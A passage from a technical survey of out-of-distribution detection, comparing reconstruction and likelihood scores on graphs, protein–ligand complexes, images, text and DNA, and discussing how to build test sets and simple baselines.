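This also casts doubt on the explanation for GR-MOOD's weak results. Across the three IC50 splits, GR-MOOD averages 69.7% and PGR-MOOD 89.7%. If cosine similarity were the main problem, putting it back into PGR-MOOD should erase much of that 20-point gap, but it lowers performance by only 1.2 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from no longer rebuilding each molecule, which is discouraging for reconstruction as a way of scoring graphs.

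### GraphDE and inferred membership

A generative model can also score a graph by how probable it is. *GraphDE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each graph comes from one of two sources. The ID source is a learned model that predicts each edge from the features of its two nodes. The OOD source gives every pair of nodes an edge probability of ½. GraphDE's score is the probability that a graph came from the ID source, so a low value means OOD.

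The formula turns out to be close to a reconstruction score. Write $\ell_A$ for the ID model's cross-entropy error on one node pair, and c for the assumed share of ID graphs. The log-odds of membership are then

$$\ln\frac{P(\mathrm{ID}\mid A,X)}{P(\mathrm{OOD}\mid A,X)}=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+\sum_{\text{pairs}}(0.693-\ell_A).$$

The 0.693 is −ln ½, the model's error on a pair when it gives the correct answer a probability of ½. A pair counts towards ID if its error is lower than this and towards OOD if it is higher. With c = 0.9, a ten-node graph with a mean error of 0.60 has log-odds of 6.4, or a 99.8% probability of being ID. With a mean error of 0.75, the probability falls to 41%.

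Unlike an autoencoder, GraphDE can't copy edges from its input, because its edge model uses only node features. However, this also means the model ignores how the edges fit together. If every node has the same features, a hexagon and two triangles get the same score. The score is also a sum over node pairs, so its magnitude grows with the graph. Of two graphs with a mean error of 0.60, the larger is rated more likely to be in-distribution. With 100 nodes, the log-odds of being in-distribution are above 460.

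GraphDE also uses the membership probability during training. It computes the probability for each training graph, this time using the label too, and gives less weight to graphs that look like outliers. It then refits the model and repeats the process. In GraphDE's detection tests, 30% of the training data were outliers, which came from a different source than the OOD test graphs.

GraphDE reached an AUROC of 95.5% on images converted to graphs, where the OOD graphs had noisy features, but only 69.2% on the DrugOOD molecules and 72.2% on Collab, a set of collaboration networks. Simply counting nodes would give an AUROC of 100% on Collab, because its ID graphs have at most 45 nodes and its OOD graphs have more. Li, Wu and colleagues say that GraphDE was best on seven of nine combinations of dataset and measure, but in their table it was best on six.

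### Likelihood on protein–ligand complexes

Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, use the diffusion model itself to compute a probability. They study complexes in which a small molecule, the ligand, sits in a protein pocket. The nodes are the ligand's atoms and the nearby amino acids, each with a type and a position in space. An edge connects every pair of nodes and is labelled with the distance between them, so novelty comes from the types and geometry, not from which edges exist.

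Their dataset, PDBbind, has 19,443 complexes. They held out seven protein families as OOD test sets, trained on 10,510 of the remaining complexes, and used another 1,167 as an ordinary validation set. They also tested on CASF2016, a benchmark of 285 varied complexes, after removing the training examples most similar to it.

The diffusion model defines a fixed path, without random steps, from each complex $x_0$ to a point $x_1$ in the noise. The log-likelihood is

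$$\log p(x_0)=\log p_1(x_1)+\int_0^1\mathrm{tr}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)dt.$$

The first term is the Gaussian log-density at the end of the path. The function f gives the direction and speed of movement, and the integral corrects for how much the path spreads nearby points. In a one-dimensional example where the training values have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the path stretches distances about tenfold. A value of 0 stays at 0, while a value of 3 ends near 30, where the Gaussian density is 90 times lower than at 0. The correction is the same for both values, so the likelihood under the model is also 90 times lower for 3 than for 0.

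Eight of the nine test sets ranked sensibly by likelihood. The validation set scored slightly below the training data, CASF2016 scored lower, and most of the held-out families scored lower still, with HIV proteases the lowest. The carbonic anhydrases scored higher than the training data, even though the model had never trained on that family.

Graber and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of these complexes, whose ligands have unusually few atoms. Generative models of images also tend to assign higher likelihoods to simple inputs. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) corrects for this bias in image models with a ratio of likelihood terms. Ligand size can't be the whole explanation, because the transporter proteins had by far the largest ligands but only intermediate likelihoods.

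The likelihoods also helped predict where another model would fail. GEMS, a network trained on the same complexes to predict how strongly a ligand binds, made larger errors on sets with lower median likelihood, with a correlation of −0.88. That correlation covers eight sets and excludes the carbonic anhydrases, the one case where likelihood was known to be misleading. Graber and colleagues add a theorem that bounds how often GEMS makes large errors on complexes from the training population. The theorem assumes that some increasing function of the negative log-likelihood already bounds the error, and it gives no guarantee for OOD complexes.

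### Scoring the path to noise

To deal with the carbonic anhydrases, Graber and colleagues also measured the path to noise itself. They reason that the model has learned a smooth path for familiar complexes but has little to guide it on unfamiliar ones, which therefore take longer and more erratic paths. One of the 18 features they computed is tortuosity, the ratio of the path's length to the distance between its ends. A path that goes three units right and four up has a length of 7 and ends that are 5 apart, so its tortuosity is 1.4. Other features measure sudden changes of speed, bursts of strong correction, and how differently the model treats neighbouring points. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) likewise describes scores for images that use the noising process instead of a rebuilt image.

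With the log-likelihood, that makes 19 numbers per complex, which Graber and colleagues compress to 15. They then estimate one density for ID complexes and another for OOD complexes, and use the log of their ratio as the score. For comparison, they run five standard outlier detectors on GEMS's internal vectors and keep the best of the five for each test set. They also run Rate-In, which measures how easily random deletions disturb GEMS. The table gives AUROC, with the path classifier's accuracy in the third column.

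| Test set | Path features | Accuracy | GEMS vectors | Rate-In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV proteases | 96.3 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.9 |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 95.1 | 95.6 | 72.8 | 33.7 |
| HSP82 chaperones | 93.9 | 88.8 | 65.9 | 43.9 |
| Urokinase-type activators | 88.8 | 78.7 | 92.8 | 66.4 |
| Serine/threonine kinases | 84.2 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 58.1 |
| Estrogen receptors | 75.4 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 54.1 |
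| CASF2016 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 55.4 | 44.4 |
| Transporters | 63.9 | 59.8 | 91.9 | 74.1 |

The carbonic anhydrases, which had looked more familiar than the training data, become one of the easiest sets to detect. The path classifier is best on six of the eight sets. The GEMS vectors do better on the other two, the urokinase-type activators and, by a wide margin, the transporters.

Only the diffusion model is unsupervised, although Graber and colleagues describe the whole method as completely unsupervised. They fit the OOD density to labelled examples from the family they then test on, and fit a new classifier for each family. The AUROC of 95.1% therefore measures how well the 19 numbers separate carbonic anhydrases from the training data when examples of both are available, which would not be the case for an unknown family. The detectors that use GEMS's vectors learn only from ID complexes.

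The labels may even explain the fix. A classifier trained on data that include carbonic anhydrases can learn, without path features, that they typically have unusually high likelihoods. Running the same classifier on likelihood alone would settle this, but Graber and colleagues give no figures for that test. They do report that likelihood was the most useful of the 19 numbers and that several path features were nearly as useful.

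A second possible confound is that, according to Graber and colleagues, the ID complexes for these tests came from the training data. The diffusion model had therefore been trained on the ID complexes but not the OOD ones, so the classifier may partly detect whether a complex was in the training data. Running the classifier on the validation set, whose complexes resemble the training data but were not used for training, would show how large this effect is. They ran this test for Rate-In, which performed at chance, but not for the path features.

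### Generating examples instead of rebuilding inputs

Other recent work uses diffusion to generate training data. *GDDA* (2024) addresses the case in which a graph of a known class comes from a new domain and should count as ID. It trains on labelled graphs from several domains to learn which changes are acceptable, and it uses diffusion models to generate additional graph vectors with a controlled shift. It detects OOD graphs with an energy score and doesn't use the diffusion model's reconstruction error.

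*Balanced Anomaly-guided Ego-graph Diffusion Model for Inductive Graph Anomaly Detection* also generates graphs, specifically ego-graphs, which consist of one node and its surroundings. Both methods need generated examples that resemble the outliers the detector will meet, rather than a noise level that separates familiar graphs from unfamiliar ones. That resemblance is just as hard to check before anyone has seen those outliers.

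## How reconstruction scores on images and text compare

Researchers found reversed scores on images years before Kim and colleagues described the reconstruction flip on graphs, and have since tried many fixes. Text detectors avoid part of the problem by predicting hidden words instead of reconstructing visible ones. Some of these methods rely on things graphs lack, such as a fixed order or a good measure of similarity, so only a few transfer easily.

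### Pixel error

For an image autoencoder, the usual score is the mean squared difference over the picture's D pixel values:

$$S(x)=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}(x_d-\hat x_d)^2 .$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with a fixed position, so the original and the reconstruction can be compared value by value without matching them first. But a small shift in position can greatly increase the error. Suppose an image has black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 1. If the decoder rebuilds the stripes one pixel too far to the right, every pixel is wrong and the mean squared error is 1, the maximum. A plain rectangle of mid-grey (0.5) has an error of only 0.25.

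Pixel error can still work when OOD images look very different from ID ones. Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, use it to detect OOD inputs to models that estimate distances from a single photo. They keep the trained model's encoder fixed and train a new decoder to rebuild ID photos from its features. In one set of tests, German driving scenes are ID, and the OOD images show Indian roads, computer-generated streets or indoor rooms. They report better detection than existing uncertainty estimates. One clear advantage is that the encoder learned to estimate depth, so its training never rewarded copying the input.

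Graham and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on CIFAR-10, which contains small photos of animals and vehicles, and tested it against SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. The AUROC was 3.2%, so when a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 photo, the house number had the lower error about 97% of the time. When they trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 99.4%. The two figures add up to 102.6%, much like GLADC's on the AIDS molecules, so the autoencoder ranks the images in nearly the same order whichever collection it was trained on.

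Kim and colleagues compare their graph results with a case from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which a model trained on 7s rebuilds some 4s better than some 7s. The original example, in *Diversity-Measurable Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2023), shows one badly distorted 7 with a higher error than a 4, and the MNIST experiment described in that paper trains on all five odd digits. The ID images vary, so a model strict enough to reject a 4 also rebuilds unusual 7s badly. The errors of individual 4s and 7s can therefore overlap, but this doesn't mean that 4s as a group are easier to rebuild.

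### Perfect reconstructions far from the training data

An autoencoder can also perfectly rebuild an input that is far from the training data. Suppose every training point has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). A linear autoencoder needs only one number to store such a point. It rebuilds (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25, but it rebuilds (1000, 1000) with no error.

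Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for linear autoencoders in general. With the best possible weights and centred data, such a model rebuilds x as $xVV^{\top}$, where the columns of V are the main directions in which the training data vary. Any point of the form $a=cV^{\top}$ comes back unchanged, because

$$aVV^{\top}=cV^{\top}VV^{\top}=cV^{\top}=a,$$

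and c can be as large as one likes.

Nonlinear networks with ReLU units can behave as if they were linear once an input lies beyond the edge of the training data. No further units switch on or off there, so the network applies the same linear map however far the input moves. Sigmoid units level off instead, which limits this problem, but in Bouman and Heskes' experiments, networks with sigmoid units still produced low reconstruction errors in the empty space between two clusters of training points.

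Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. They searched the code space for low errors and decoded a point well away from the training codes. The image resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. These errors must be sums over pixels, since a mean over values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. A two-number code is too small to copy arbitrary images, so copying doesn't explain the low error.

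The search is biased towards finding anomalies with low error, because the decoder produced the image itself and the error is small whenever the encoder maps it back to nearly the same code. The experiment therefore proves that such images exist, but not that a detector will encounter them often. The effect also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and in some runs the low-error regions vanished in one epoch and returned in the next. Someone who has only ID data can't tell from the training loss whether a particular model has the fault, so Bouman and Heskes' advice to search for such inputs before relying on a detector seems sound.

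### High likelihoods for simple images

Another score is the probability density that a generative model assigns to an image. Researchers usually report it in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) computed it with Glow, an invertible network that turns images into Gaussian noise and gives an exact density. FashionMNIST, in the second row of the table, contains greyscale images of clothing.

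| Training images | Training set | New ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Both models assign higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images than to the images they trained on. The gap is about one bit per value, which adds up to some 3,300 bits across the 3,072 values in each image. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal with variational autoencoders and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The reversal was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. It didn't occur when SVHN was the training data and CIFAR-10 was the OOD data.

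The arithmetic is the same as for the community graphs. Suppose a model has learned that a pixel value varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the OOD images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected negative log-likelihood is 1.42 nats for the training images and 1.04 for the OOD ones, because the irreducible part falls from 1.42 to 0.73 and the wrong standard deviation adds only 0.32. Nalisnick and colleagues likewise trace the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model.

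In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) identify the cause as image complexity. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each was a single flat colour. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at every step, although none of the images resembled a photo. They also measured each image's complexity by its file size after standard compression, such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9. They conclude that file size alone would detect OOD images about as well as likelihood does, so the generative model adds little on these tests.

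Diffusion models have this bias too. According to *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, image complexity strongly affects the likelihood terms from low noise levels. That makes sense, because at those levels the model must account for fine detail, and simple images have little of it.

### Correcting the likelihood

Serrà and colleagues subtract the complexity:

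$$S(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}-L(x),$$

where L(x) is the compressed file size in bits per dimension. A high score means OOD. If a house number costs the model 2.4 bits and the compressor 2.0, it scores 0.4. If a CIFAR-10 photo costs 3.5 and 5.5 bits, it scores −2.0. (The compressor's figures are invented.) The model finds the house number easier in absolute terms, but it beats the general-purpose compressor only on the kind of image it has learned. The table gives AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

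| Test images | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 2.4 → 100 | 0.6 → 100 |
| SVHN | 8.3 → 95.0 | 8.3 → 92.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 62.1 → 86.3 | 62.4 → 77.6 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photos) | 66.3 → 71.6 | 64.2 → 58.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (other object classes) | 58.2 → 73.6 | 52.6 → 53.5 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 56.4 → 61.8 | 50.6 → 51.4 |

The correction works very well on simple images and much less well on photos of similar complexity. Serrà and colleagues compare each test collection with the training images themselves, so a perfect novelty score should give 50% on new CIFAR-10 images (last row). Glow's corrected score gives 61.8%, so part of its 73.6% on CIFAR-100 probably comes from Glow having trained on the comparison images.

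Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a second generative model in place of the compressor. They train it on damaged copies of the ID data, in which they replace a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%. The damage destroys objects but mostly preserves broad statistics, such as how much of an image is black background. The score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

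where $p_{\theta_0}$ is this background model and a low value means OOD. With FashionMNIST as ID and MNIST as OOD, the AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4%. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it rose from 9.5% to about 93%. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage with the help of other OOD images, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10, though they say simulated ones can serve instead.

*Resultant* (2024) derives that the ratio helps only when the background model gives OOD data a higher average log-likelihood than ID data. Otherwise, subtracting the background log-likelihood makes the separation worse. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the user must first identify the background statistics and train a model for them.

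Another approach treats a likelihood that is too high, as well as one that is too low, as a sign of OOD data. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue that ID images need not lie where the density is highest. If 3,072 values each follow a standard Gaussian, the most probable image has every value at 0, but samples almost always lie about 55 units away from it. Their test checks whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual likelihood of ID data, so it can flag the house numbers, whose likelihood is unusually high.

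### Repairs that keep the reconstruction

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, add a second check to the pixel error. They measure how far the input's code z is from the codes of the training images:

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)} .$$

μ is the mean of the training codes, and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. In the earlier example, (1000, 1000) has no reconstruction error, but its code is hundreds of times larger than any training code, so the distance exposes it. The distance can't help if the unfamiliar input lands among the ID codes, and Bouman and Heskes warn that this happens too.

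Graham and colleagues use a diffusion model to reconstruct each image from 100 noise levels. They compare each reconstruction with the input using both pixel error and a perceptual distance, LPIPS. LPIPS compares the features that an object-recognition network computes for the two images, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel error does. They standardise the 200 results using held-out ID images and average them.

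The table gives AUROC from their tests, and each heading lists the in-distribution (ID) dataset first. "Density of states" fits a one-class classifier to three numbers that Glow computes for each image, including the image's likelihood.

| Method | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | FashionMNIST / MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.1 | 99.0 | 52.3 | 8.5 |
| Typicality | 88.6 | 97.1 | 40.3 | 81.1 |
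| Density of states | 96.4 | 98.9 | 54.6 | 98.1 |
| Autoencoder | 3.2 | 99.4 | 75.3 | 75.0 |
| Autoencoder with code distance | 4.5 | 99.3 | 71.8 | 94.9 |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 37.8 | 90.4 | 60.2 | 91.8 |
| Diffusion, 100 noise levels | 97.9 | 99.0 | 68.5 | 97.4 |

The code distance helps considerably on MNIST but has almost no effect on the house numbers in SVHN. Using 100 noise levels instead of one raises the SVHN result from 37.8% to 97.9%, but some of the gain may come from LPIPS, because the one-level version uses only pixel error. The full method is still worse than a plain autoencoder on faces. It also scored 50.5% on mirrored CIFAR-10 photos, though this is hard to count as a failure because mirrored photos still show ordinary objects, such as trucks.

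Rebuilding an image from so many levels is slow, taking 5,050 runs of the network per image even with a fast sampler. In 2024, Heng and colleagues proposed a signal that needs less computation, based on how quickly an image's path to noise changes and how sharply it bends. Graber and colleagues, who adapted the idea to molecules, report that it resisted the complexity bias on image benchmarks.

DMAD, a method by Liu, Chang and colleagues, handles the distorted 7. It stores a set of typical codes and replaces each part of the input's code with the nearest stored one, so the decoder can produce only typical images. A second network then estimates, first coarsely and then finely, how far each pixel must move to turn the typical image into the actual input. The anomaly score is the largest remaining error plus the largest movement multiplied by a weight. Turning a typical 7 into an oddly drawn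 one takes only a modest bend, whereas a 4 should leave a large error or require a drastic bend.

On Ped2, a set of surveillance videos of a walkway, DMAD reached 99.7%, and removing the deformation step lowered the score by 9.4 points. Only a variant for industrial inspection deforms the image before rebuilding it, although Kim and colleagues describe DMAD itself that way. The variant scored 99.5% on a standard set of product photos, one point above the detector it builds on. Liu, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure suits changes in shape and may fail on anomalies in colour.

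### Predicting words instead of rebuilding text

An autoencoder could compress a sentence and rebuild it, but the usual text score comes from prediction. A language model reads the words so far and gives a probability for each possible next word. The score is the perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position t and N is the number of words. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely words. Models such as BERT instead predict a masked word from the words on both sides. A detector can mask each word in turn and average the errors in the same way, at the cost of one run per word.

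Text detectors avoid the worst fault of large autoencoders, which is copying the input, because the model has to predict each word without seeing it. But some familiar text is hard to predict, which is the same problem described earlier for masked atoms. Meaningless repetitive text, like a flat-colour image, can be easier to predict than familiar data, because the next word is obvious after a few repetitions, and so it can get a lower perplexity than ordinary prose.

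Perplexity is good at detecting unfamiliar wording, such as a legal contract given to a model of film reviews, because nearly every word raises the score. It is worse at detecting a new meaning in familiar wording. Suppose a bank's chatbot has learned from questions about cards, and a customer asks "How do I cancel my mortgage". If the model gives the first five words a probability of 0.5 each and "mortgage" 0.01, the perplexity is 3.8. A clumsily worded question about a card, with a probability of 0.2 for each word, has a perplexity of 5. The detector ranks the card question as more novel because averaging over the words dilutes the effect of "mortgage", just as averaging over the atoms of a long alcohol dilutes the error on its one oxygen.

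In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), Arora, Huang and He compared language-model scores with a classifier's confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets. The language-model scores did better when the background changed, such as the style or genre, and worse when the meaning changed. Both kinds of score mostly failed on examples that researchers had designed to be difficult.

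Ren and colleagues also tested likelihood scores on DNA, another kind of sequence. They trained a model to predict the next letter (A, C, G or T) in 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The OOD fragments came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood alone reached an AUROC of only 62.6%, partly because it depended heavily on the share of G and C, which varies between bacteria regardless of the rest of their genetic content. Dividing by a background model's likelihood raised the AUROC to 75.5%, compared with 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. That is still far below the results on images, perhaps because old and new bacteria are often closely related, while clothes and digits have little in common.

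Large language models are trained on so much text that few topics or styles are new to them, so a text can have low perplexity and still be unrelated to the data behind a particular application. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, a 2024 paper by Andi Zhang and colleagues, uses this breadth by comparing the likelihood a pretrained model assigns to a text with the likelihood assigned by a copy fine-tuned on ID text. The pretrained model serves as the background model, so there is no need to corrupt data to train one.

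In the bank example, suppose the pretrained model gives "mortgage" a probability of 0.2 and gives every other word the same probability as the fine-tuned model does. The log ratio is then ln(0.2/0.01) = 3.0 for the mortgage question and 0 for the clumsy question, so the ranking is now correct.

A developer in 2026 can also describe the accepted topics in a prompt and ask a large model whether a request fits. The prompt specifies which changes are acceptable, though this method doesn't use a reconstruction score.

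### What is different about graphs

| | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the parts | Fixed grid | Fixed sequence | None |
| What the score compares | Pixels or learned visual features | Predicted and actual words | Edges and node features |
| Error signals | Usually one | One | Two, on different scales |
| Typical model | Trained on ID images, sometimes with help from a pretrained network | Large and pretrained | Small and trained on ID graphs |
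| What makes an input easy | Flat areas of colour | Repetition and stock phrases | Few edges or a regular pattern |

The lack of node order matters less for autoencoders that keep one code per node, because their output doesn't have to be matched to the input. It is a bigger problem when a detector has to measure how similar two graphs are. An image network trained on many photos can assign a high similarity to two pictures of stripes. GR-MOOD's nearest equivalent was a GNN trained on the ID molecules, and its similarities for ID and OOD molecules overlapped heavily. Small changes are also more likely to alter what a graph represents. Moving the oxygen in ethanol by one position produces a different substance, while a digit moved by one pixel is still the same digit.

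Pretraining is also harder, because graphs from different fields share no common format. Every colour photo has the same three channels and most English texts use the same words, but a column of X may stand for carbon in one dataset and for the word "protein" in another. The format is more consistent within chemistry, and GR-MOOD started from a pretrained model, but that model was pretrained on only 113,000 small organic molecules.

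Structure error and feature error can cancel out when they are added, a problem with no counterpart in perplexity. Suppose the OOD graphs have simpler structure than the training graphs but more unusual features, so that their mean structure error is 0.1 lower and their mean feature error is 0.1 higher. With equal weights, the mean total error is the same for both sets of graphs. Keeping the two errors separate, as MUSE does, avoids this.

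The far-away points that Bouman and Heskes describe are a danger mainly for features. Entries of A can only be 0 or 1, so no adjacency matrix lies far outside the range of the training data. But a transaction amount in X can be a thousand times larger than any in training, and a ReLU decoder may extend a trend it learned in training to that amount. Limiting the range of the features, or separately flagging values outside it, is a simple precaution.

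### Which repairs transfer to graphs

The practice of treating unusually low errors as suspicious transfers most directly to graphs. Much like the density-of-states method, MUSE takes several numbers from a trained model and passes them to a one-class classifier. The evidence is mixed, since MUSE did well when Kim and colleagues tuned it with labelled anomalies but poorly when Lu and Yan tested it without them.

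Subtracting complexity is harder because a compressor reads a graph in some order. A ten-node graph has 45 possible edges, so listing them takes at most 45 bits. Choosing one of the 3.6 million orders of its nodes can account for almost 22 of those bits, which have nothing to do with the graph itself. The compressor also has to recognise the right kind of pattern. The idealised community graphs show how much depends on this, with errors and compressed sizes per node pair in natural units:

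| | Training graphs | Unseen graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error | 0.611 | 0.441 |
| Minus the size from a compressor that finds communities | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Minus the size from a compressor that uses only density | −0.081 | −0.248 |

The first compressor corrects the flipped ranking, because only the part of the error that measures unfamiliarity remains. The second leaves the ranking wrong, because both kinds of graph have nearly the same density. Correcting for the number of nodes and edges therefore helps when graphs differ in size, but it can't prevent a flip caused by a stronger pattern.

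Ren and colleagues' background model fails on the same example. Flipping 15% of the entries in the training graphs lowers the edge probability within groups from 0.7 to 0.64 and raises it between groups from 0.3 to 0.36. The background model's errors are 0.619 on the training graphs and 0.504 on the unseen ones. This satisfies the condition in *Resultant*, and the reversed gap shrinks from 0.170 to 0.054. But both models have lower error on graphs that follow the pattern more closely, and this effect is stronger in the main model, so the difference between their errors ranks every graph as before. The ratio removes statistics that the two models share, but the pattern itself causes the reversal here.

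GraphDE already uses a likelihood ratio, but its second model gives every edge a probability of ½. That model assigns the same likelihood to every graph with a given number of nodes, so the ratio can correct only for graph size.

Kim and colleagues scored graphs both by GAE's reconstruction error and by a one-class classifier applied to each graph's code. Averaged over both choices of normal class and all ten datasets, the AUROC was 66.1% with the reconstruction error and 69.4% with the classifier, which did better on nine of the ten. On Protein, the classifier raised the AUROC from 45.8% to 71.7% in the direction that had flipped but lowered it from 76.7% to 52.9% in the other. The classifier replaces the reconstruction error, whereas Denouden and colleagues add a distance to it, so a combination might do better. However, no distance between codes can separate graphs that the encoder maps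 to the same code, such as the hexagon and the two triangles.

Rebuilding from many noise levels should be possible with existing graph diffusion models, and it would remove the need to pick one level without labels. It may help less than it does on images. At heavy noise levels, the idealised model still rebuilds the more regular community graphs with less error, so including those levels adds reversed scores to the average. Graham and colleagues also relied on a perceptual distance, which has no good equivalent for molecules.

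Graber and colleagues used the shape of the path to noise to detect OOD protein–ligand complexes, but their classifier needed labelled OOD examples. The atoms in those complexes also have positions in space, which makes the complexes more like images than a citation network is.

DMAD's deformation looks like the hardest repair to transfer to graphs. Kim and colleagues point out that dropping nodes or changing edges can alter a graph's meaning, and that few methods deform graphs safely. In an image, moving pixels is separate from changing their brightness, so the amount of movement adds information to the pixel error. But when a graph decoder keeps the original node order, the smallest structural change is adding or removing an edge, which the structure error already counts. A graph version would need larger operations that preserve meaning, such as lengthening a carbon chain, and someone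 would have to define them separately for each field.

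## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

A reconstruction score works on some graphs but not others, so a developer has to test it on data like their own. Testing comes before choosing a threshold, because no threshold can fix a score that ranks graphs in the wrong order. The developer also has to make most decisions without examples of the OOD graphs that the detector will receive in use.

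### Building the test data

The test data should differ from the training data in the way the detector is meant to flag. If a chemist wants a warning about new core structures, the test set should contain core structures that are absent from the training data. If molecules from a new laboratory are acceptable, the test set should include some and count them as ID.

The easiest way to build an OOD set from labelled data is to hold out a class. This tests whether the detector can detect the difference between the labelled classes, but A and X may contain little information about that difference. For example, two almost identical molecules can differ in toxicity. On the four toxicity datasets in UB-GOLD, none of the 18 methods exceeds an AUROC of 71.5%. A low AUROC on such data may be due to the choice of labels as much as to the detector.

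Pairing two datasets needs no class labels, but the datasets may differ in many properties, and the detector may need only one of them to separate the graphs. Suppose the ID graphs have 20 nodes on average and the OOD graphs have 30, both with a standard deviation of 5. If sizes are normally distributed, counting nodes gives an AUROC of 92%, even if the graphs are otherwise alike. A difference in density can have the same effect. When UB-GOLD pairs AIDS with DHFR, all ten of its end-to-end neural detectors score at least 93.9%, so these datasets probably differ in a simple property of this kind.

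Splitting a single dataset by size or scaffold keeps the source the same and is closer to how a chemist would encounter new molecules. However, a detector can solve a size split by counting atoms, and the same may be true of a scaffold split. On IC50 drug data, Wang and colleagues report that OCGTL scores 97.4% on the size split and 96.0% on the scaffold split, while GLADC scores 39.6% and 38.4%. Most of the other detectors also score similarly on both splits, which suggests that the held-out scaffolds differ from the familiar ones in size.

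Making a controlled change to a graph gives the clearest evidence about what a detector responds to, because the developer decides what stays fixed. For example, swapping the endpoints of two edges changes which nodes are linked but keeps every node's degree the same. However, real OOD graphs may never differ from in-distribution graphs in this way.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection Goes Neighborhood Shaping*, propose something between the two, for single nodes. They argue that holding out a class, or generating OOD data by altering features or edges, oversimplifies the task by turning it into a familiar problem about features or domains. Instead they divide the nodes of a real graph by a structural property, such as

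$$\mathrm{tri}(i)=\frac{2T(i)}{d_i(d_i-1)},$$

where T(i) is the number of triangles through node i and $d_i$ is its degree. This is the share of the node's pairs of neighbours that have an edge between them. Nodes with high values are ID and nodes with low values are OOD. Two other splits use squares and fully connected groups.

These splits test structure, but computing the property directly would solve them perfectly, so a good score doesn't prove that a detector captures any structure beyond triangles. The direction of the split also probably favours autoencoders. An inner-product decoder tends to predict edges among nodes with similar codes, which suits nodes in tight groups. If the split were reversed, the same decoder might reconstruct the OOD nodes better.

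Each of these tests needs a control with no distribution shift. The developer splits held-out ID graphs at random, calls one half OOD, and runs the same code. The AUROC should be close to 50%. A clearly higher value means something other than distribution shift separates the halves, such as accidental training on one of them.

A small number of test graphs makes a result less precise. UB-GOLD's test on BZR has 17 ID graphs, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by almost six points. SIGNET scores 80.8% on this test with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but that measures only the variation across five training runs with different random seeds. With 17 ID and 64 OOD graphs, the standard error from the choice of test graphs is about five points.

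### Baselines that need no neural network

Simple measurements are worth testing as detectors before training an autoencoder. For whole graphs, these include the number of nodes, the density, and the mean and spread of the degrees. For single nodes, DegNorm combines degree with the length of the feature vector and exposes the previously described flaws in injected outliers.

A simple count doesn't say in advance whether large or small values are suspicious. A two-sided score avoids the choice:

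$$S(q)=-\ln\big[2\min\{\hat F(q),\,1-\hat F(q)\}\big],$$

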